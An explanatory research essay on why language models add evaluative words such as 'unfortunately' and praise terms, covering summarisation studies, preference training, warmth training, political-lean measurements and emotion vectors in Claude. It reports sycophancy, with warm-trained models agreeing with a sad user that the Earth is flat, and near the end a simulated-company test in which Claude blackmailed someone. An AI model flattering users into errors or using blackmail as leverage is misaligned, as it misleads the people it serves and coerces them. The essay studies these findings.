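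Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing is a guide for editors on spotting undisclosed AI text. One of its main complaints is that models inflate a subject's importance while losing the details, so that the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". According to a passage quoted in DeFAANGed's *Wikipedia on how to spot AI-generated writing*, models attach claims of significance even to dull material such as etymology and population data. The guide also covers their use of advertising language, especially about culture. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) reproduces the guide's example of a passage on the Algerian city of Douéra, which "captivates both residents and visitors alike" with its "coastal charm".

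"Captivates" and "charm" express the writer's own evaluation, and an encyclopedia article shouldn't need them. If the guide is right about how common such words are, searching only for "unfortunately" would miss most of the evaluation in this kind of text, because nearly all of it is praise.

However, the guide gives examples but no rates. Its writers describe it as advice, not policy, and warn that people also write this way. Editors notice the worst cases, and they rarely know what the person using the model asked for. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that AI detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, many of them self-promotional. A business owner may well ask a model for a flattering article, in which case the user requested evaluative words such as "captivates".

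Models can also remove such language on request. *Seeing Like an AI* reports that when models were asked to make Wikipedia passages neutral, human raters preferred the results to Wikipedia editors' own edits. In one case the models deleted "gimmick", which a human editor had kept. In another, a model replaced "noted", describing a photographer, with a longer phrase that was just as flattering, so a model can add evaluation even when asked to remove it.

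### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Text | Compared with | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by GPT-4 (Jiang and Hyland) | Students' essays | Word list, with matches checked by hand | About half as many attitude markers |
| Articles, guides, posts and abstracts (Zanotto and Aroyehun) | Human texts of the same kinds | Emotion word list | Less emotion, especially negative |
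| Edited essays (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Students' own revisions | Emotion word list | More positive and more negative words |
| Edited arguments (Huber and Niklaus) | The original texts | Sentiment classifier | Slight drift towards neutral |
| News summaries (Xia and colleagues) | The original articles | Classifier and model judge | Mostly softer, sometimes darker |
| Interview summaries (Alessa and colleagues) | The original interviews | Model judge | Changes in both directions, slightly more towards neutral |
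| Encyclopedia introductions (Hadad and colleagues) | Wikipedia | Model judge | Similar pattern, with more praise for some politicians |

The task probably matters most. Zanotto and Aroyehun used word lists related to those of Abdulhai and colleagues but got opposite results, so the choice between a word list and a classifier can't fully explain why findings differ. In one study the models wrote from a title or a short prompt, and in the other they were told to improve someone's argument. A model may well treat stronger language as an improvement, while summarizing requires it to leave things out.

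Models tend to be positive in tasks that call for evaluation. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), models giving personal advice had an average sentiment score of 0.84, compared with 0.13 for replies from an online community. The models also used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" at a fairly steady rate on every topic, while people saved them for emotional ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists adverbs that AI uses more than people do in reviews of scientific papers, and many are compliments, such as "admirably", "impressively" and "elegantly". The user wanted an opinion in these cases, so the positive language isn't evaluative leakage. But the steady use of therapeutic words suggests that a tone can spread to subjects that don't call for it.

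The choice of baseline also affects the size of a result. GPT-4's 1.68 attitude markers per 1,000 words is about half the students' rate and about a quarter of the 6.4 that Hyland found in research articles. Studies of editing and summarising avoid this problem by comparing a text with its own source, but they measure only how a model changes existing text.

The models also differ, ranging from systems that were already old in 2024 to the browsers of early 2026. No study ran both an old and a current model on every task, so it is too early to treat the results as a trend over time.

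### A lower average with new judgements

A model can make texts less emotional on average and still add judgements that were not in the source. Suppose it summarises 100 articles, 20 of which contain five evaluative words each while the other 80 contain none. It keeps one evaluative word in its summary of each of the 20 opinionated articles, and adds one, such as "sadly" or "flashpoint", to its summaries of ten of the plain ones. The total falls from 100 evaluative words to 30. Measured by the average, the model has removed 70% of the evaluation, but ten of the summaries contain a judgement that the journalist did not make.

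The browser study shows the same pattern in real summaries. The classifier labeled 49% of the articles negative, compared with 35% to 38% of the summaries, even though in each browser hundreds of articles labeled neutral had summaries labeled negative.

Condensing a text can both remove evaluation and add it. Suppose a local paper takes 900 words to describe a council debate, including an angry resident, a joke by the mayor and a vote of five to four. A two-sentence summary will leave out the resident's anger, which lowers the emotional score. The model may also shorten the account of who said what to "a bitter vote", which adds its own judgement.

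The most relevant figure for factual answers is how often models add evaluation to neutral material, because the user's question contains no evaluation to soften. Xia and colleagues' 8.8% is the nearest available estimate, but a rough one. It includes cases like the fire, where only the order of events changed, so the share of summaries with a new negative word is probably lower. The classifier also detected only negativity, so it would have missed an added "thankfully" or "impressive". The figure also comes from summaries, which stay close to one article, while a model answering a question has to word the whole answer itself.

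## Which stage of training produces the words

No published study seems to have tracked evaluative words throughout a model's training. Researchers have examined individual stages, usually with other words or phrases, such as "I'm sure", "nuanced" and "goblin". Their results show several ways "unfortunately" could become common in an assistant's answers, but not which of them is responsible.

### Pretraining

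A model that imitates people learns where they use a phrase as well as how often. Zhou and colleagues searched Stack Exchange posts in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Per million words, "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times in questions and 104 times in answers, while "it could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. Many people who wrote "I'm sure" were admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error".

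People who answer technical questions write things like "Unfortunately, there's no way to do that", so a model could come to associate "unfortunately" with answering questions in general. Some of the evaluative words in its factual answers would then come from help forums. Counting how often "unfortunately" appears in help forum posts would be an easy way to test this.

Pretraining may also affect what a model later learns to reward. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on comparisons of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love"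 highest, while a Llama-based model that the same developer trained on the same comparisons scored "Freedom" highest.

To check that the result did not depend on one question, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They also used psychologists' lists of words for "agency", such as "success", and "communion", such as "friends". For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked answers, 3.67 to 2.33 on average. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

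The pretrained versions of two small Gemma and Llama models already showed the same contrast, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap between the families narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data made it smaller, and with about 100,000 comparisons little difference remained between Gemma and Llama. But models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma-based and Llama-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that team used a method that preserves more of the original model.

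This is good evidence that raters' choices don't completely overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. It is only indirect evidence about evaluative leakage, because the question asked for an evaluation and the answers were single words. If the result extends to full answers, two developers could use the same ratings and still produce models that apply evaluative words to different things. For example, one model might write "unfortunately" more readily about a lost liberty, and the other about a divided community.

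### How a slight preference grows

Preference training can turn raters' slight preference for a word into a large increase in its use. Suppose a model can write every answer about bad news in two versions that differ only in whether they include "unfortunately". Before preference training, the model includes the word in 2% of these answers, so the odds of it appearing are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Raters who compare the two versions choose the one with the word 52.4% of the time, so the odds of them preferring it are 0.524 / 0.476, or about 1.10.

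A reward model typically turns these choices into scores. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the preference odds, which here is about 0.096. During training, the model tries to raise its score but pays a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and training runs until the best balance between the two, the result is:

new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

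β is typically well below 1, so the exponent is large. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the odds increase by a factor of 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Answers with "unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.1% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 12% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 71% |

This can happen even if no rater likes the word very much. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same balance. Training usually stops before reaching that balance, so actual increases may be smaller. But a second round of training that starts from the new model can multiply the word's odds again.

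A word can also become more common when raters have no preference for it. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), post-training steadily reduced the uncertainty in the first token of answers from two families of open models. Suppose this change squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. If "Unfortunately" has a 60% chance of opening an answer and the only alternative has 40%, its chance rises to 69%. If it starts at 10%, it falls to about 1%. The word would then become more common where it was already the likelier opening and rarer where it was not.

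### Words that post-training favours

Juzek and Ward looked for words that preference training may have promoted. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the post-trained Instruct model. They then compared how often each word appeared in the two models' continuations.

"Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the Instruct model, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The reported increase of 8,342% for "nuanced" means little, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in all of the base model's output. "Radar" was also on the list, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

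Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. For these words, post-training moved the model away from human usage. In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that 21 overused words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific preprints than in abstracts written by ChatGPT, so simple imitation is a poor explanation for their overuse.

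Juzek and Ward compiled 32 overused words from earlier research, and the Instruct model used 28 of them more often. A few of the 32 are evaluative, including "commendable", "groundbreaking", "invaluable", "meticulous" and "meticulously", so at least one of these five must have become more frequent. All five are praise, and none of the 32 words expresses regret. Abstracts are also written to promote papers, so a model may use less praise when it explains how a bill failed.

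The procedure can't show that preference training was responsible, because the Instruct model had also been trained on example answers and for safety. So Juzek and Ward tested raters' preferences directly. They used Llama to generate many versions of the same abstracts, discarded any with the best-known AI words, and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 raters, mostly from Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Many failed the attention checks or answered too fast, which left 4,039 usable ratings.

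Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, and each person rated about 20 pairs. Their other analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split could be chance. The significance they report for that analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero, not with 50%. The preference may be real, and the formula shows that it would be large enough to matter, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems.

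The results for "nuanced" don't fit the reward explanation well. When the version with more favoured words contained "nuanced", raters preferred it in 46.6% of ratings, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Raters seemed to dislike the word that had risen most. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out to participants, as "delve" had in their earlier experiment. If so, people's tastes in 2025 are an imperfect guide to those of the raters who trained the model. "Unfortunately" is a much more ordinary word and probably wouldn't arouse the same suspicion.

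### What reward models score highly

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes a more thorough test of what preference training rewards. The researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for each Llama-based model and 256,000 for each Gemma-based one, including fragments of words and computer code.

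Positive words scored higher on average, as they should for that question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. The reward models were therefore scoring words by how well they suited the question, not by how cheerful they were. If that holds for longer answers, a reward model could score "unfortunately" after bad news as highly as "thankfully" after good news.

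Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this still held for eight of the ten models on the worst thing, five on the greatest thing and two on the best thing. This bias would favour "unfortunately" over "lamentably", but it doesn't show whether a reward model would prefer "unfortunately" to no comment at all.

A researcher could easily test whether the reward model favors "unfortunately" by taking factual answers about bad news, adding the word to a copy of each and comparing the scores. Running the same test on answers about the defeat of bills with opposite aims would show whether the model scores expressions of regret higher only when one side loses. Because both tests use whole answers, they would be more informative about evaluative leakage than any ranking of single words.

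### An accidental reward for goblins

The best-documented case of a reward changing a word's frequency is ChatGPT's use of "goblin". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of the word rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

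The habit also spread to other personalities. OpenAI explains, in a passage quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, that later training can reinforce a rewarded "style tic", especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples or preference data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

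A sympathetic style could spread in the same way. A developer might reward "sadly" and "I'm sorry" in conversations about grief, and later find "sadly" in answers about tax law. An extra "unfortunately" looks like normal English, so it would be harder to notice than the goblins, which OpenAI's employees saw as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Training for warmth

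Developers can also change a model's tone deliberately, without using comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly while keeping the facts. The rewritten responses used more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models on them, from a small Llama to GPT-4o.

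The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The abstract lists an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tasks.

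The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. In one example, a user who felt down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

Warmth itself probably caused the extra errors. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same responses did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also performed normally on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

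Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by how closely a text resembled the way people write to friends rather than strangers, and did not count evaluative markers. Much of what they trained was sympathy for the user, which isn't evaluative leakage. But their training data drew equally on six kinds of request, one of them factual, so they also trained the models to be warm when answering the kind of question where "unfortunately" would be leakage.

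The experiment also weakens Juzek and Ward's reasons for blaming preference training. A few thousand example answers were enough to change a model's tone, so the examples used to train Llama Instruct could have changed its vocabulary too.

### Drift towards neutral

In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training makes models less emotional. They trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, first on example summaries and then on comparisons. In English, sentiment variance fell from 0.72 in the source texts to 0.54 in the summaries. It also fell in seven other languages, most of all in Hungarian, from 0.64 to 0.40.

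Summarising alone could lower the variance, so the model trained only on examples is a better comparison than the source text. In a separate set of results, that model's summaries had a variance of 0.210, compared with 0.138 after DPO and 0.121 after training with a reward model. Preference training reduced the variance by at least a third. Krasitskii and colleagues don't explain why these figures are so much lower than the 0.54 for English.

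Their explanation of the drift is less convincing. They attribute it to the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, partly because the variance fell from 0.58 to 0.44 as they raised β, the penalty's strength, from 0.05 to 0.2. But the penalty normally keeps the model close to the one trained only on examples, whose summaries were more emotional, so a stronger penalty should have preserved emotion. Their own breakdown also shows the reward raising positive and negative words slightly more than neutral ones, so something else may explain the fall.

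Sentiment variance also measures how much sentiment changes within a text, not how emotional the text is. Suppose the four sentences of a post score −4, +3, −3 and 0, for an average of −1 and a variance of 7.5. A three-sentence summary that says "sadly" throughout might score −1, −1 and −1. The summary is as negative as the post on average, but it would count as more neutral under Krasitskii and colleagues' measure because its variance is zero. Krasitskii and colleagues also kept only source texts with a clear sentiment, so their experiment doesn't measure how often models add evaluation to neutral ones.

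The drift towards neutral and the results on warmth are compatible because post-training moves a model towards whatever the examples contain or the raters prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues used examples that comforted the user, while people judging summaries probably care more about accuracy and length than about feeling. The two studies also measured emotion towards different things. A chatbot could leave the anger out of its summary of a Reddit post and still express sympathy to the user.

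Both tendencies could affect the same sentence. Suppose an article says that "heartless officials abandoned the town". A model that has learned to be both neutral and kind might write, "Unfortunately, the agency closed its office there." This is calmer than the original, but the model has added an expression of regret that wasn't in the article.

### Echoes of the prompt

Some evaluative wording comes from the user's message rather than a lasting habit of the model. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "The painting reveals", preceded by a positive, neutral or negative sentence. The models tended to continue in the mood of the preceding sentence, more so when it was negative. Larger models in the same family were less affected.

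The added sentences may not have been as irrelevant as intended. After "She received an angry phone call", one model wrote that the painting revealed "a dark secret about her husband's past", which is a sensible way to continue a story that begins with an angry call. Köprü and colleagues also counted any rise in the matching sentiment as an effect, however small, so chance alone would produce a rate of around 50%. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The paper's abstract says instructions can't prevent the problem, but its introduction says they can.

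In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models evaluated the narrator's actions in one condition and received the same post as a message from the user in the other. When the model was addressing the narrator, between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the critical judgements disappeared.

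Part of this difference may reflect the instructions, because only the first condition asked for an evaluation. A model that doesn't criticise a user who hasn't asked for criticism is arguably behaving well. The comparison between emotional states avoids this problem, since the post and the request stayed the same. On these posts, Gemini withheld or softened its criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often when it had information about the user's emotional state. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects across the models.

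The writer of one post recognised that an acquaintance they disliked was on trial, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. A model asked to evaluate this called it highly unethical. When replying to the writer, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better. When told that the writer had been feeling sad, it said satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

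Li and colleagues measured the judgement a response expressed and deliberately ignored its tone, so they did not count words like "unfortunately". The users were also describing their own conduct, which invites judgement far more than a question about a bill does. The finding still matters for measurement because, like OpenAI's charged political prompts, a message that reveals sadness or anger can change which evaluations a model makes. An "unfortunately" in reply to "I'm gutted, what happened to the climate bill?" may echo the user's disappointment.

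### Following one model through training

The most informative experiment would give the same neutral, descriptive prompts to one model at every stage of its training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open models that make this possible, with known training data and a saved version, or checkpoint, after each stage: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 2 has checkpoints after pretraining, training on example responses, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Apertus went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so comparing it with OLMo 2 helps to separate the effects of the two.

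Base models are hard to test with questions because they continue text and do not reliably answer. A researcher could put "Question:" and "Answer:" around each prompt, but this might make the base model imitate a school quiz, where evaluative markers are probably rare. Juzek and Ward's method avoids this problem, since every checkpoint could continue the same half-finished explanations. The researcher could also give the later checkpoints ordinary questions.

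The researcher would next count the evaluative words in each checkpoint's answers and in the text that checkpoint was trained on. For pretraining, that text is the explanations of similar events in the training data, and for training on examples, it is the example answers. For preference training, the researcher would take pairs in which only one answer contains "unfortunately" and count how often that answer was preferred. Longer answers are more likely to contain any given word, so the two answers in each pair should be about the same length.

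The data could show even a slight preference. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the conversational version of OLMo 3 learned from about 260,000 pairs of answers. If 2% of the pairs had "unfortunately" in only one answer, there would be 5,200 to compare, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A preference of 52.4% would be more than three standard errors from an even split.

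| Result | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| The base model uses markers as often as similar training text, and later stages change little | Pretraining |
| The rate moves towards that of the example answers after practice on them | Example answers |
| The rate rises after preference training, and preferred answers contain more markers than rejected ones | Raters' preferences |
| The rate rises after preference training, but preferred and rejected answers contain equally many | Sharpening, or a side effect of rewarding something else, such as warmth |
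| Markers are common only after emotional prompts | The user's wording |

A matching pattern would still be only a correlation. To test the cause, a researcher could repeat preference training from the same starting checkpoint with "unfortunately" deleted from every answer in the pairs. If the word no longer became more common, its use in the original pairs had caused the rise. If it still became more common, the model had probably learned a more general tone that includes the word.

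OLMo 3 provides another comparison, because its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without examples or preference pairs. They rewarded some of these versions only for mathematics or code, so a change in how often those versions wrote "unfortunately" would be very unlikely to come from raters who liked the word.

The example answers may come from other models. The version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering was trained on about 2.3 million examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If "unfortunately" became more common at that stage, the cause could be those two models' preference training, which nobody outside the companies that made them can inspect.

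A negative result in open models would not rule out an effect in commercial ones. *Not X, but When* applied part of this design to "not X but Y" in Chinese, with 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The commercial models used the construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, and the highest reached 1.41. Whatever made the commercial models overuse the construction was largely absent from the open ones. If the same is true of "unfortunately", only the companies could trace its source, by running the experiment on their own checkpoints.

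## Whether the words reveal a disposition

A model with a disposition would lean the same way whatever the topic or wording. The closest published test of this is by Buyl and colleagues, who asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. They asked only for descriptions, so their prompts resemble the factual questions where "unfortunately" in an answer would count as leakage.

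### How 19 models described political figures

Buyl and colleagues chose politicians, activists, soldiers and other public figures who had Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Each model answered in all of these languages that it supported.

In the experiment, a model first answered a short request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model was then shown its answer as a text that "someone" had written, and rated the writer's probable opinion of Snowden on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Snowden as a former contractor who became famous for leaking classified information, and later rated the description neutral.

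The researchers also tagged the figures by what they supported or opposed, such as the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. American models answering in English differed sharply from Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to others, mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

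That comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, but each also made a difference when averaged separately. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to China's supporters and very negative about its critics. Answers in English, French and Spanish favoured figures associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism, while answers in Russian were more critical of the West. Grouping the models by region gave broadly similar divisions, except that models from Arab countries were less favourable than the rest to figures associated with human rights and equality.

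Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures who stood for inclusion and sustainability, and Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

This is good evidence for the weak reading of disposition, which requires only that a model's evaluations lean consistently one way. But the ratings cover whole descriptions, so they reflect both the choice of facts and the evaluative words, which the researchers did not count separately.

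The averages are also relative, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall average for each tag and for each language or region. They show whom a model favours more than other models do, but not how much evaluation it adds overall. A model that praised everyone lavishly could get the same result as one that praised everyone faintly.

### The same model as writer and judge

Because each model rated its own descriptions, a difference between two models' scores could come from how they wrote the descriptions or how they rated them. Suppose two models, X and Y, each describe a group of human rights activists, and each rates both sets of descriptions from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

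| Descriptions written by | Rated by X | Rated by Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.50 |

If each model rates only its own descriptions of activists, X scores 0.70 for favourability and Y scores 0.50. Only 0.05 of that gap comes from the descriptions themselves, because both models rate X's descriptions 0.05 higher than Y's. The other 0.15 arises because X gives higher ratings than Y to the same text. Subtracting each model's average rating would correct for a tendency to rate all text highly, but not for a tendency to see descriptions of activists in particular as flattering.

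*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* avoids a related problem by using expert ratings for the ideology of politicians' parties. It argues that model-generated scores would be circular, since the models being tested would help define the categories used to measure them. Buyl and colleagues could reduce the problem without collecting new descriptions by having every model rate every other model's text, or by having people rate a sample.

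In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had models write about 290 public figures, including American senators, governors, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini labelled every model's text as negative, neutral or positive. Conversational models tended to be more positive about figures on the left than about those on the right.

Using one model to judge all the texts makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can distort the overall result. If GPT-4o mini were more likely to rate texts about Democrats as positive, every model would seem to lean left. Part of the gap could also depend on which politicians were on the list, because an accurate account of a politician with a criminal conviction will sound more negative than an account of one without. Rozado also asked for commentary, which invites more evaluation than "Tell me about Edward Snowden" does.

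The two studies agree only in part. Rozado combined the sentiment scores with three other measures, including political questionnaires, and ranked 20 conversational models from least to most biased. Grok came second and two versions of Gemini came last, which fits the contrast Buyl and colleagues found between them. But Buyl and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-4o ideologically similar to Grok, while Rozado ranked it 17th, close to Gemini. At least one of these methods must be measuring something besides a general political lean.

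### A lean that changes with the language

If a model favours China's critics when a user writes in English and its supporters when the user writes in Chinese, the word "disposition" hardly fits the pattern. Imitation is a simpler explanation, because different people write in each language. Saying that the model has a separate disposition for each language would leave the word with very little meaning, since the same argument would allow a separate disposition for every change of wording.

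Language seems to have a large effect. When Buyl and colleagues compared every combination of model and language, the main dimension on which they differed ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in the three Western European languages were mostly towards the progressive end, and those in the other three towards the conservative end.

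However, a lean can vary with the language and still be partly a property of the model. Suppose Gemini and Grok both become more conservative in Russian, but Gemini remains the more progressive of the two. The difference between them would then be stable even though both positions changed. The published comparison of Gemini and Grok covers only English, so it can't show whether this happens. The averages by region are not a reliable test either, because each model answered only in languages it supported. If models from one region supported a different mix of languages, language could account for part of the regional difference.

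*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and argues that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is also true of descriptions, changing the language would change the strength of a lean the model already had, which is easier to reconcile with a disposition. Rozado found that base models lean in the same direction as conversational ones, but much less. That is consistent with post-training playing a role, but base models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean. The reward models used in post-training can also inherit values from pretraining, so a lean added in post-training could still come partly from pretraining.

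No published study seems to have repeated either experiment on the models of late 2026. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) covered the study of political figures as new research when it appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, but the study used models from 2024. A later version of Grok wrote an encyclopedia that praised several of Donald Trump's allies more than Wikipedia did, which is some indirect evidence that Grok's lean has lasted.

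### Emotion vectors in Claude

On the strong reading, an internal state sets the direction of a model's evaluations and also drives its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied a possible example, emotion vectors, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model reads and writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a pattern in these numbers that goes with an emotion concept, such as sadness.

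To find the vectors, the researchers had Claude write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. Claude wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so that the vectors would reflect more than a single word. For each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text.

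They then compared the vectors with Claude's preferences. Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers turned its choices into an Elo score, as in chess rankings, for each of the 64 activities. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In separate prompts, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each vector was as Claude read the activity's description.

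The more active the "blissful" vector was, the more Claude tended to prefer the activity, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. A correlation of 0.71 means one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). These are two striking examples from a long list of emotions, so a typical vector would correlate less strongly with Claude's preferences.

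A correlation can't show that the vectors influence the choices, so the researchers also steered Claude by adding an emotion vector to its activations for half of the activities and leaving the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a rise of 212 and 15% of the time after a fall of 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also had larger effects when added (r = 0.85).

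This is the best evidence so far that something resembling an attitude inside a model can drive its choices. But the researchers added the vector to the words that described the activity, which may have worked like inserting "delightful" before "data entry". Claude may have come to see the activity as more pleasant without any change in its preference for pleasant activities.

Post-training also changed how active the vectors were just before Claude replied. Vectors for gloomy and reflective states, such as "brooding", "vulnerable" and "sad", became more active, while those for more outgoing states, such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful", became less active. The change was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Claude's preferences changed much less. The post-trained model mostly preferred the same activities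 as the base model, but was less willing to do harmful tasks.

A model might write "unfortunately" more often if it were gloomier and less often if it were calmer. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test "unfortunately" in factual answers, so their results support neither guess. They have most of the tools for the experiment, since their 171 emotion vectors include ones for "regretful", "sorry", "sad" and "sympathetic". They could measure these vectors just before Claude writes "unfortunately" about a failed bill, then suppress them and see whether the word disappears. If it disappeared from answers about both sides' defeats, the vectors would carry a general tone of sympathy. If Claude wrote the word more often about one side's defeats, and suppressing a vector removed that imbalance, the vector would be a good candidate for the state that the strong reading requires.

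### A state or a concept

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the Anthropic team found representations of emotion concepts, not functional emotions. In their view, the two main functions of emotions are to help a person interpret a situation and to reorganise how the person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while.

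They accept that Claude does something similar to interpretation. But the same human emotion produces varied patterns of brain activity, so they say a single consistent "fear" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word. They find even less evidence of reorganisation. A vector changes what Claude writes, as anything else in the context can, but they see no sustained change in its attention or speed.

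Goldenberg and Gross's criticism matters more for the word "emotion" than for the strong reading. A state can drive both a model's wording and its choices without speeding up its decisions. They cite the Anthropic team's result from a simulated company in which Claude could blackmail someone. Increasing the "desperate" vector and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. A pattern that affects conduct this much is relevant to dispositions, whether or not it is called an emotion.

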